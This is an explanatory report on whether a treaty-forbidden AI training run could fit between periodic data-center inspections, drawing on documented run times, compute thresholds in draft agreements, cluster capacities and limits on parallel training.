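# Frontier training run durations and treaty inspection intervals

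## The question: can a forbidden run fit between two inspections?

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. It begins with a network whose parameters, the numbers that determine its output, are more or less random. Thousands of specialized chips then process a huge body of text and other data, adjusting the parameters slightly at each step until the network predicts the data well. Developers call this phase pretraining. Post-training then adjusts the same parameters further, for example by rewarding good answers. Here, "run" alone means pretraining.

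Several research groups have drafted treaties that would forbid training runs above a certain size, mainly because they fear that larger models could become dangerous in ways nobody can foresee or reverse. The simplest way to check compliance is to send inspectors to data centers every few weeks or months. Large runs also last weeks or months, so a government that wanted to cheat might start one as soon as the inspectors left, finish it, and remove the evidence before they came back. Whether that would work depends on a few durations.

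No treaty limiting AI training is in force as of December 2026. On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop within a year a global framework for AI risks with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

### What a run leaves behind

During a run, the operator periodically saves the model's full state in files called checkpoints, so that a hardware failure destroys only some hours of work. The training software also writes logs, which record which machines took part, when, and how fast the model's error fell. The chips draw a lot of power day and night, and the cooling plant has to remove the heat. The run produces a finished model, which is also a file.

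The operator controls the checkpoints, logs and model, but it has less control over electricity records, because a utility or a foreign intelligence service may have its own figures. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, argue that anyone who knows a data center's total energy use can roughly estimate how many operations its chips performed, though perhaps only well enough to catch large violations.

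### Why the limits count FLOP

Treaty drafts and laws measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers. Nvidia's H100, the usual reference chip, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. Training achieves only part of that speed, and 40% is a reasonable working figure for this share, called utilization.

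The drafters would prefer to limit what a model can do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but they limit computation instead because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. Computation is easier to define, and developers know the amount in advance. In a recital of the EU's AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lawmakers reason that large runs take so much planning that a provider can tell before training ends whether a run will cross a threshold.

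But the computation needed for a given level of capability falls as algorithms improve, by about a factor of three each year on the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 10^23 in two years. A fixed limit would therefore allow increasingly capable models. If governments lower the limit to keep up, it will cover smaller runs, which finish sooner on the same chips and so are harder for periodic inspections to catch.

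### Where the lines are

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. The limit for post-training, including any further training of models that existed before the agreement, would be 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need an advance report and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. These limits are low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24.

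Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (that is, with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips) would have to stand in a declared, monitored facility. Each country would register its clusters within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. The number 16 comes partly from a calculation of run time. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit precision, which doubles the chips' peak speed, and 50% utilization, and find that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilization the same chips need almost five years:

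10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 1.56 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 1,800 days

On either assumption, a cluster small enough to escape registration is too slow to be of much use on its own.

Other drafts are more lenient. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which ban training runs above a set amount of total computation: the one at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. Both drafts with the 10^27 limit also cap computing speed, one at 10^19 FLOP per second and the other at 10^20. A speed cap sets a minimum duration for a run of a given size. At 10^19 FLOP per second, a run of 10^27 FLOP takes at least 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years; at 10^20, it takes at least 116 days. Inspectors can also check a speed cap more easily than a limit on total computation, because they can count chips on any visit, while the total depends on what the chips did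 between visits.

Two existing laws use FLOP thresholds, but neither bans training above them. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and is therefore classed as "with systemic risk", if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may contest the classification, according to the Commission's *Article 52* summary.

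California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. Large developers above that threshold must publish a safety framework, report assessments of catastrophic risk to the state and protect whistleblowers, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Developers count as large if their annual revenues exceed $500 million, and the duties took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. For a treaty, the European and Californian numbers mainly help to indicate scale.

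### Kinds of inspection

Inspections differ mostly in how much warning the operator gets. A scheduled visit happens on a date both sides know. A short-notice visit can happen at any time, with only hours or days of warning. Both can take place without any suspicion, but a challenge inspection requires a government to present evidence about a particular site and demand access. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the host country must then open the site within 24 hours, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. The draft also requires consensus in an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so as worded, either could block an inspection on its own soil.

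Continuous monitoring means inspectors stay at the site or leave behind instruments they trust, such as tamper-proof cameras, power meters and network traffic monitors. Scher and colleagues want this at every declared cluster, and they want chips switched off where inspectors still can't tell what the chips are doing. If all of that worked, a declared site would have no unmonitored gap between visits.

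Continuous monitoring may not be available in time. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that most verification methods still need years of research and development. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are fairly optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*, but still expect that verifying rules for data centers would take a few years of serious effort. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspection visits as deployable now, though they take a lot of labor and "cannot provide continuous monitoring". So a treaty signed soon might well depend on periodic visits for its first years. Even Scher and colleagues allow for less physical access at sensitive places such as military data centers.

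A visit alone also reveals little about past computation, because inspectors can count chips but a chip looks the same whatever it computed last month. Wasil and colleagues think that inspections could probably detect forbidden runs only if the chips kept some form of activity log. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the data center keep a register of what its chips do. Inspectors would verify the entries, and the operator would show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained to allow a violation.

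Inspectors would need nearly complete records of chip use to rule out a forbidden run. At 40% utilization, a run at the limit of 10^24 FLOP takes about 694,000 H100-hours. A data center with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days, so the run would use about 3% of them. Inspectors who could account for 95% of the chips' time still could not rule it out.

All this applies to declared sites, those on a country's register. An undeclared site has no visit schedule, and inspectors reach it only if somebody finds it first. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably pick out data centers above roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts, and that detection gets much harder below that size. They can't rule out deliberately concealed sites of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs nothing that large. *Verifying International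 Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) raises an intermediate case, a declared data center with hidden rooms that hold undeclared chips. More frequent visits to declared halls do little to uncover either undeclared sites or hidden rooms.

### The basic condition

Take a declared site, a visit schedule that the operator knows, and no monitoring in between. The visit gap is the time from one inspection to the next. Run time is the time from the start to the end of training, and cleanup time is what the operator then needs to remove the traces it controls. If the operator starts as soon as the inspectors leave, they will see neither the run nor its leftovers on their next visit, provided that

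run time + cleanup time < visit gap

Suppose the run takes 60 days and cleanup takes 5. These are round numbers for illustration, and recorded run times vary a good deal. If inspections are 90 days apart and the run starts right after one, cleanup ends on day 65, which leaves the operator 25 days to absorb delays such as hardware failures.

With visits 30 days apart, the inspectors arrive on day 30, when the run is half done, and again on day 60, before cleanup has started. To fit the run and the same 5 days of cleanup between visits, the operator would have to finish training in less than 25 days, which would take at least 2.4 times the computing power. That is expensive but plausible, so judging the visit interval requires knowing how fast a determined government could train.

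Inspectors who are present during a run may also fail to recognize it. Data centers run heavy workloads for permitted reasons too, such as serving existing models to customers. Scher and Thiergart expect that distinguishing between these uses by power consumption alone would be difficult if a state were trying to mislead inspectors, and somewhat more feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code. The basic condition is therefore generous to the inspectors, because it assumes they catch any run in progress during a visit.

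How late inspectors catch a forbidden run also matters. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries and how long each has to respond if the other secretly moves ahead. Computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, so a cheater needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. In Gan's example, that time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years. Once it drops below 6.89 months, in month 18.9, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. The inputs are assumptions and the months are not forecasts, but the same reasoning applies to inspection schedules. If cheating begins right after an inspection and the next one is 90 days away, about three months of the response time can pass before anyone knows.

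Among other simplifications, the inequality assumes that a run is one unbroken computation in one place. But checkpoints let developers stop and resume training, and they can also spread a run over several sites, so a forbidden run may not need a single gap long enough to hold all of it. This assumption therefore makes the inspectors' job look easier than it is.

The condition also assumes that the operator can predict the visit. If inspectors came at random times, the operator could not know how many days it had, and if they gave one day's notice, an operator that needed five days for cleanup would be four days short. Finally, the condition assumes that no evidence survives cleanup. An electricity record held by someone else, or an activity log that the operator can't alter without inspectors noticing, would preserve the evidence long after day 65, so a visit on day 90 could still expose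 a run that had ended a month earlier.

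## How long frontier training runs last

Frontier training runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gathered run times for 38 frontier language models released since 2020, counting a model as frontier if it ranked among the five largest by training computation when it was published. The group fitted a line to the logarithm of run time against publication date and found that run times grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5), doubling roughly every two years.

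On this trend, frontier runs reach 8.6 months around May 2027. The estimate is about 7.5 months for a frontier model published now and a little over three months for one published in mid-2024. A 7.5-month run is too long to fit between quarterly inspections.

But a treaty may forbid runs far smaller than these. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets its limit at 10^24 FLOP. The largest known run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, or 500 times that limit. A government could pass the limit without a frontier-sized run, so individual runs of known size are a better guide to how long that would take.

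### Documented runs

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,384 H100s. People often quote 54 days as the length of this run. That figure comes from a failure log in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which covers a "54-day snapshot period" of pretraining with 466 interruptions. The full run took longer. Meta's model card, which Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page reproduces, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model:

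30,840,000 ÷ 16,384 ≈ 1,882 hours ≈ 78 days

This assumes that the run used all the chips throughout. If it used fewer at times, it lasted longer. It's also unclear whether the hours include interruptions. Meta reports more than 90% effective training time, so if the card's total excludes interruptions, the run could have taken up to 87 days. With five days of cleanup, a 78-day run fits between visits 90 days apart, but an 87-day run doesn't.

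Beam, a model that the AI developer Reflection described in November 2026, took much less time. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), pretraining lasted 21.9 days on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion of them for any one token (a word or piece of a word), and it trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so the total is

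6 × 23.4 × 10^9 × 23.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The run used over three times the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. At its average pace, it passed that limit after about six and a half days. All of pretraining, plus five days of cleanup, would fit between monthly visits with three days to spare.

Reflection trained well below the best speed its chips allow. Utilization was 21% when training ran steadily. Only 77% of the elapsed time went into steps that were kept in the final model, because the job had to recover from failures 103 times and a typical restart took about an hour. The company used the cluster for something else for a total of 1.7 days. Engineers had fixed many of the faults by the last fifth of the run, which took 3.4 days. At that pace, the whole run would have taken 17 days. At 40% utilization and with no interruptions, it would have taken a week on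 the same chips.

Smaller models don't necessarily train faster. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model that used 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP over all its training stages. Beam's pretraining alone used nearly 60 times as much. The smaller model's main pretraining phase still lasted about 23 days, on at most 512 chips. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) gives 36 days for a model with 2 billion parameters and 49 days for one with 7 billion. The developers expected a third, with 40 billion, to take around 215 days. These figures count effective training time, so they exclude delays from hardware failures and from queues once other users had access to the cluster.

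| Model | Report published | Scale | Pretraining time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 16,384 H100s | about 78 days |
| Salamandra 2B | February 2025 | 2 billion parameters | 36 days |
| Salamandra 7B | February 2025 | 7 billion parameters | 49 days |
| Salamandra 40B | February 2025, during training | 40 billion parameters | about 215 days (forecast) |
| EngGPT2 | March 2026 | 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP in all stages, up to 512 chips | about 23 days |
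| Beam | November 2026 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 6,144 GB300s | 21.9 days |

Run time in these cases depended at least as much on how many chips the developer had as on how large the model was. Llama 3.1 405B took 11 times as much computation as Beam but only 3.6 times as long. The longest run in the table was for a mid-sized model trained on a shared cluster. To estimate how long a violation would take, inspectors therefore need to know what hardware the operator could use as well as the compute threshold.

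### What published run times leave out

A published duration usually covers pretraining only. After pretraining Beam, its developers spent almost four days on midtraining, an intermediate stage on more specialized data and longer texts. They then spent about four weeks on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. One after the other, the three stages take about 54 days, compared with 22 for pretraining alone. The reinforcement learning ran on about 10,500 chips, so it used more than twice as much chip time as pretraining.

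That matters under the draft agreement's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training. Going by the peak speed in the *Beam* report, 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second for each chip, the fleet could have performed at most

10,500 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 28 × 86,400 ≈ 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP

in four weeks. The limit is about 0.2% of this. Most of the chips were generating the model's attempts at tasks, and only a fifth to a sixth of them were updating the model. Even if a treaty counted only the second group, those chips would have passed the limit at little more than 1% of their peak speed. So this stage would almost certainly have been a violation on its own, whatever had happened in pretraining.

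EngGPT2's later stages added about 18 days to the initial 23, though on fewer chips. An operator has to fit such stages into the same gap between inspections only if it wants the finished model before the next one. Otherwise, it can keep the pretrained model and develop it further after that inspection.

Developers also run many experiments before the final run, and some attempts fail. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) is unusually explicit that its table of GPU-hours covers only the stages that led to the released model and excludes tests, discarded runs, retries and ablations (experiments that remove one ingredient to see what it contributes). Epoch AI has used stock-market filings by the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai to compare the cost of final training runs with all spending on computation for research and development. In theory, a company that can learn from the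 leaders should need fewer experiments, as should a government copying published methods. MiniMax's figures fit this idea but Z.ai's don't, and with three data points in all, Epoch AI considers the evidence inconclusive.

A treaty may allow small experiments that stay below its threshold. An operator could then do most of its preparation openly and would have to hide only the large run. The length of the final run therefore matters more to inspectors than the length of the whole project, provided the run succeeds on the first attempt.

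Most models have no adequate public record of run time. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 disclosure criteria. Only two releases met the criterion on development duration, and only two met the one on computation for the final training run. Some of the others gave partial figures, such as GPU-hours without enough detail on what they covered. Outsiders can download all 41 models. Disclosure isn't clearly improving, since successive releases in the same family lost credit on the computation criteria ten times and gained it six times. Epoch's 38 frontier models are likewise only those for which it had an estimate of duration. If developers with unusually short or long runs tend not to disclose them, the trend of 1.4 times a year may be off, and nobody outside the companies can say in which direction.

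### Why very long runs don't pay

Chips and training methods keep improving, so a developer who starts a run today commits to ones that will soon be out of date. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) uses this to derive a formula for the longest run worth doing.

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and wants the best possible model by a date T. On the day S it buys chips, settles on a training method and starts the run, which lasts until T. The later it starts, the more computation each dollar buys and the more each operation achieves. If these two improvements together grow at a continuous rate g per year, the useful computation by the deadline is proportional to

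e^(gS) × (T − S)

The first factor rises with a later start and the second falls. To find the best start date, set the derivative with respect to S to zero:

e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1] = 0, so T − S = 1/g

The best run time is therefore 1 divided by the growth rate. Growth rates in this formula are natural logarithms, which can simply be added: if software improves threefold in a year, it contributes ln 3, or 1.099. Epoch AI uses that figure for software and 1.35 times a year for computation per dollar:

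1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 1 ÷ (1.099 + 0.300) ≈ 0.715 years ≈ 8.6 months

At these rates, delaying the start of a 12-month run by one month makes the tools about 12% better but shortens training by a twelfth, so the run does 3% more useful computation. The same delay takes away a fifth of a five-month run, which then does 10% less. The two effects balance for a run of 8.6 months. Anyone who trains for longer can expect a rival to start later, spend the same money and have a better model on the same day.

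The result is quite sensitive to the rate of software progress, which Epoch puts at 2 to 6 times a year. With hardware progress held at 1.35 times a year, the limit is 12.1 months if software improves 2 times a year and 5.7 months if it improves 6 times. When Epoch varies all the inputs together, it gets a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, collects three estimates of software progress that range from just under 3 to about 4 times a year. Fourfold progress would put the limit at 7.1 months. Newer hardware data make less difference. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that chip performance per dollar has grown by 1.49 times a year since 2023. Combined with threefold software progress, that rate gives a limit of 8.0 months.

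When frontier runs will reach the limit is even less certain, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If run times stop growing, the group expects that either total computation will grow more slowly or developers will train on more chips at once.

### Rising budgets

Growing AI budgets give developers another reason to wait, and treating spending as a third growth rate shortens the limit considerably. Epoch AI leaves spending out of the 8.6-month figure, reasoning that a developer can, with some engineering effort, add newly bought chips to a run in progress. The developer then doesn't have to delay the start to benefit from next year's budget.

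This is exactly right if only hardware improves. In that case, as Sevilla and colleagues show, spending drops out of the formula altogether. But if software improves too, and the developer has to fix its training method at the start, some of the effect remains, because chips that arrive late in a long run still work with the old method. In May 2026 they added an equation for this case to their article. With h, s and i as the growth rates of hardware, software and investment, the best run time L satisfies

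(1 + s/(h + i)) × hL + si/(h + i)² × (e^((h + i)L) − 1) = 1

The 2022 rates give 10.2 months, but their software rate came from image recognition and was much lower than current estimates for language models. Epoch's current hardware and software rates, with spending growing 3.5-fold a year, give about 6.4 months. So 8.6 months is probably somewhat high even if the model is right, though 6.4 is still within Epoch's interval.

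### Do developers behave this way?

Past runs provide little evidence that developers choose run times this way. In 2023 a student project tested the model on 95 runs with known durations and found that the runs used chips that were about two and a half years old on average. Buyers timing their purchases to get the most computation per dollar would be unlikely to use chips that old. Longer runs also got much more computation per dollar than shorter ones, which suggests that many developers could have gained by training for longer. Both patterns held when the test included only the longer or larger runs. Several researchers who train open models said they didn't plan around future hardware at all.

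The theory's reasoning also has weaknesses. It assumes smooth progress, but new generations of chips arrive every year or two, so a developer who postpones a three-month run by a few weeks will usually get the same chips. Epoch AI acknowledges the assumption and doesn't expect sudden jumps to change its conclusions much. A more serious problem is that chips are still valuable after a run ends. The owner can use them for the next model or rent them out, so buying them shortly before the deadline wastes less money than the formula implies.

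The bounds did better in the test than the reasoning behind them. The longest of the 95 runs lasted 4,320 hours, or six months, which exceeded the tightest version of the limit (5.4 months at the time) but none of the others. Salamandra's 40B model, forecast to take 215 days, would also exceed the tightest versions, but its developers weren't competing to train the largest model of the year. The limit seems usable as a rough ceiling for frontier developers under competition. But it describes poorly how they decide how long to train, and there is no strong reason to expect a government breaking a treaty to stay within it.

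### How a treaty moves the limit

A treaty that slows AI progress also removes much of the reason to keep runs short. If next year's chips and methods are barely better than today's, a developer loses little by starting now and training for years.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, puts numbers on this. At present growth rates, with chip performance per dollar rising 1.37 times a year, software efficiency 3 times and spending 3.5 times, the formula gives

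1 ÷ (ln 1.37 + ln 3 + ln 3.5) = 1 ÷ (0.315 + 1.099 + 1.253) ≈ 0.375 years ≈ 4.5 months

This is shorter than 8.6 months almost entirely because it includes spending. For a world under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, Rahman assumes yearly growth of 6% for hardware, 50% for software and 3% for spending, after corresponding with the drafters:

1 ÷ (ln 1.06 + ln 1.50 + ln 1.03) = 1 ÷ (0.058 + 0.405 + 0.030) ≈ 2.03 years ≈ 740 days

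The agreement aims to stop progress in hardware and algorithms completely, but Rahman considers a partial slowdown more realistic. Software makes up more than four fifths of the sum, so the result depends mostly on how well the treaty restrains research. If software kept improving threefold a year while hardware and spending slowed as assumed, the limit would be only about 10 months.

Inspectors could easily catch a 740-day run in progress. If they visited every 90 days, they would visit at least eight times during the run, and even yearly visits would catch it at least twice. If the operator wanted the most computation for its money, a successful treaty would push it toward long runs, which periodic inspections are good at finding.

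But an operator with something to hide has other things to consider. The longer a secret run lasts, the more time there is for an employee to report it, for an intelligence service to notice the power use or for another government to demand an inspection. Rahman expects this to push violators toward shorter runs. A simple extension of the formula gives an idea of how strongly. Suppose that the risk of discovery is 5% a month, whatever the size of the operation, and that discovery costs the operator everything. The operator then wants to maximize useful computation multiplied by the chance of finishing undetected. That chance shrinks exponentially with run time, so the risk enters the sum like another growth rate, of −12 × ln 0.95 ≈ 0.616 a year:

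1 ÷ (0.493 + 0.616) ≈ 0.90 years ≈ 329 days

The 5% is only an illustration, but a risk of that size would more than halve the best run time. A 740-day run would have a 29% chance of staying secret, compared with 57% for a 329-day run.

In reality, the risk of detection depends on the size of the operation. To reach the same total compute sooner, an operator needs more chips, and with them more money, buildings or power, all of which are easier to notice. Rahman thinks this favors longer runs, and that some violators, including those training the most capable models, would probably attempt very long ones. Rahman is describing operators who spread their hardware over many small undeclared sites, where each additional site adds to the risk. In a declared data center, the chips are already in place and known to other governments. Using all of them for a month may attract no more attention than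 using a tenth of them for ten months, in which case the argument for a short run is stronger.

### A ceiling on run time, with no floor

The formula gives the longest run worth making, but shorter runs lose less than one might expect. For a fixed budget and deadline, a run of length L achieves gL × e^(1 − gL) of the useful computation that the best run would. At Epoch's rates, a three-month run achieves 67% of what an 8.6-month run does, and a one-month run achieves 28%. Matching the 8.6-month run in three months would take about one and a half times the money. At Rahman's treaty rates, which favor longer runs, a three-month run achieves 30% of what a 740-day run does. Matching the longer run would take about 3.4 times the money, which some governments would pay to avoid an inspection.

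Even these figures may overstate how much it costs to train faster, since they assume that the operator buys chips for this one run. Sevilla and colleagues point out that their model doesn't apply to developers who rent a small part of a large stock of chips. Such developers do best to wait until shortly before the deadline and then train briefly on a very large number of chips. A government that diverts part of its existing data centers for a few weeks is in much the same position. It is limited by how many chips it can take from other work and how many a single run can use efficiently.

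## How larger clusters shorten a run

How long a run takes depends on the number of operations and on how fast the chips get through them:

run time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilization)

At 40% utilization, one H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. On 10,000 H100s, a run of 10^25 FLOP therefore takes

10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days

With 100,000 chips the same run takes 2.9 days, and with a million it takes 6.9 hours, provided utilization doesn't fall.

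For Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,384 H100s, the formula gives 67 days. Meta needed about 78, so its utilization over the whole run was about 34%. Beam took three times as long as the formula gives, so the formula's 40% utilization describes a cluster that works well. That is still a sensible figure for planning inspections, because they have to catch fast violators too. An operator might train even faster by using 8-bit precision, which would halve every run time if utilization stayed the same.

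### The largest sites in late 2026

The largest known AI data center by computing capacity is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI put it at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 1,019,000, and the New Carlisle site that Amazon built for Anthropic had 818,000. Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta each had about 770,000. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 81,000. At 40% utilization, these capacities give the following run times:

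| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 81,000 (Horinger) | 8.6 hours | 3.6 days | 36 days | 357 days |
| 100,000 | 6.9 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 1,000,000 (about the size of Abilene) | 42 minutes | 6.9 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 1,475,000 (Colossus 2) | 28 minutes | 4.7 hours | 2.0 days | 20 days |

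The rows for real sites assume that a single run gets all the chips. This is often unrealistic because operators can divide a site between many jobs and users, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 serves Anthropic and the software company Cursor as well as its owner, and the buildings of a large site don't always share a network. Epoch AI also has to estimate the capacities from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

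Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents using 8-bit operations, and an H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 of these per second. The H100-equivalent figures also apply to 16-bit training for any chip that, like the H100, runs half as fast at 16 bits as at 8.

Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the computing power of the largest single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, so the shortest possible time for a run of fixed size has halved every seven months. Colossus 1, the largest site in September 2024, had 100,000 H100-equivalents and would have needed 29 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Colossus 2 can now do that run in two days. Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. By the formula, Hyperion could then do the same run in 19 hours.

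### One visit gap, two very different allowances

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated Horinger's capacity mainly from its cooling equipment. They counted the cooling units visible from space, calculated how much heat these could remove and therefore how much power the servers could draw, and used sales data to judge which chips Huawei had installed. They estimated that the site holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each worth about 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 of the older 910B. The 90% interval for the total is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

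On their central estimate, Horinger had about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, which is consistent with the 1,112,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page gave in August. Against the newest estimate of Colossus 2's capacity, the share is about 5.5%. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a fourth building should bring Horinger to 104,000 H100-equivalents in late December, which would return its share to about 7%.

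If inspectors visit both sites every 90 days and cleanup takes five days, Colossus 2 could perform 4.3 × 10^27 FLOP in the remaining 85 days and Horinger 2.4 × 10^26. In that time, Colossus 2 could repeat the largest known run, Grok 4's, eight times, while Horinger could complete about half of it.

How much cluster size matters depends on the treaty's compute limit. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, it hardly matters, because even Horinger could pass the limit in under nine hours. With a limit of 10^27 FLOP, as in two of the drafts, a run would need almost a year to reach the limit at Horinger and 20 days at Colossus 2, so quarterly visits would catch the first but could easily miss the second. Inspectors would have to visit Colossus 2 about every five days to hold it to the amount of computation Horinger can do in 90 days. Chinese negotiators would therefore have good reason to reject a uniform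 interval and ask for one based on a site's capacity.

The caps on computing speed in the two drafts with the 10^27 limit would avoid much of this problem. Colossus 2's peak speed is about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP per second, roughly 15 times the higher of the two caps. Without such a cap, the gap between the countries' largest sites would probably persist for a while. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus until at least 2028.

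Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese data centers, at Ulanqab and Wuhu, probably match Horinger or slightly exceed it. But all the 910C chips Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026 add up to only about 690,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Colossus 2's capacity. China also has other chips, but an operator would have to link many sites to use most of the country's capacity for one run.

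### Why run time can't fall without limit

Training proceeds in steps. In each step, the chips run a batch of text, often around four million tokens, through the model, calculate how every parameter should change, and apply the changes. More chips can speed up a step, but they can't run successive steps at the same time, because each step starts from the parameters the previous one changed. Within a step, each layer of the model also needs the output of the layer before it.

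A developer with more chips can give each step a larger batch. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how to change the parameters, so the model learns more per step and needs fewer steps. This works well up to a point called the critical batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use a formula from earlier research for the improvement from one step:

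improvement = maximum improvement ÷ (1 + c/b)

When the batch size is much smaller than the critical batch size, doubling it almost doubles the improvement from each training step. At the critical size, a step achieves half the maximum improvement, and at four times that size it achieves 80%. A developer who is already at the critical size and uses four times as many chips to process batches four times as large therefore trains only 1.6 times as fast, and the run takes 2.5 times as many operations.

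The critical batch size rises as a model gets better, so larger runs can use somewhat larger batches. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume it grows with the sixth root of the run's total computation, so a run 1,000 times as large can use batches about three times as large. They also cite research that found growth closer to the cube root, which would allow batches ten times as large. This growth rate is one of the main uncertainties in their results.

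The other option is to split the model itself into smaller pieces, but the speed of moving data limits how far this can go. At 8-bit precision, an H100 can do about 300 multiplications and additions in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its main memory. To keep busy, it has to use each number it fetches many times, which it can do when it multiplies large matrices (tables of numbers). Below about 900 rows and columns, it spends part of its time waiting for data. Splitting a model over more chips gives each chip smaller matrices, and the chips have to exchange more results over a network that is slower than their main memory.

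Finally, each operation takes a certain minimum time however little work it involves. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put this at about 9 microseconds for one matrix multiplication, including communication between chips. In their simplified model, each layer needs four multiplications in sequence per step, so a model with 100 layers needs at least 3.6 milliseconds for every step. They assume 20 tokens of training data per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model out of a given amount of computation. A run of 10^25 FLOP then uses about 5.8 × 10^12 tokens. With four million tokens per batch, the minimum time is

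5.8 × 10^12 ÷ (4 × 10^6) × 0.0036 ≈ 5,200 seconds ≈ 87 minutes

No number of chips could finish such a run faster. Developers often use far more data per parameter than this rule suggests, so their runs need more steps. With Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens and otherwise the same assumptions, the minimum run time would be about six hours.

### At what point extra chips stop paying off

Utilization starts to fall long before a run reaches that minimum. For a three-month run, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that utilization drops significantly once training exceeds about 10^28 FLOP, and that about 10^31 FLOP is infeasible at any utilization. These estimates are theoretical, since a test would take millions of chips. Both limits are far above any run so far, but the limits are much lower for short runs, and an operator trying to finish between two inspections would want to train in much less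 than three months.

In their analysis, the largest run that fits into a time t without a serious loss of utilization is proportional to

(b × t ÷ L)²

where L is the number of layers. They expect b and L to grow at similar rates, so the ratio between them stays roughly constant. Then a run of a tenth of the duration can perform only a hundredth of the computation efficiently. Conversely, the shortest efficient run time grows with the square root of the run's size. For 10^25 FLOP it is about

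90 days × √(10^25 ÷ 10^28) ≈ 2.8 days

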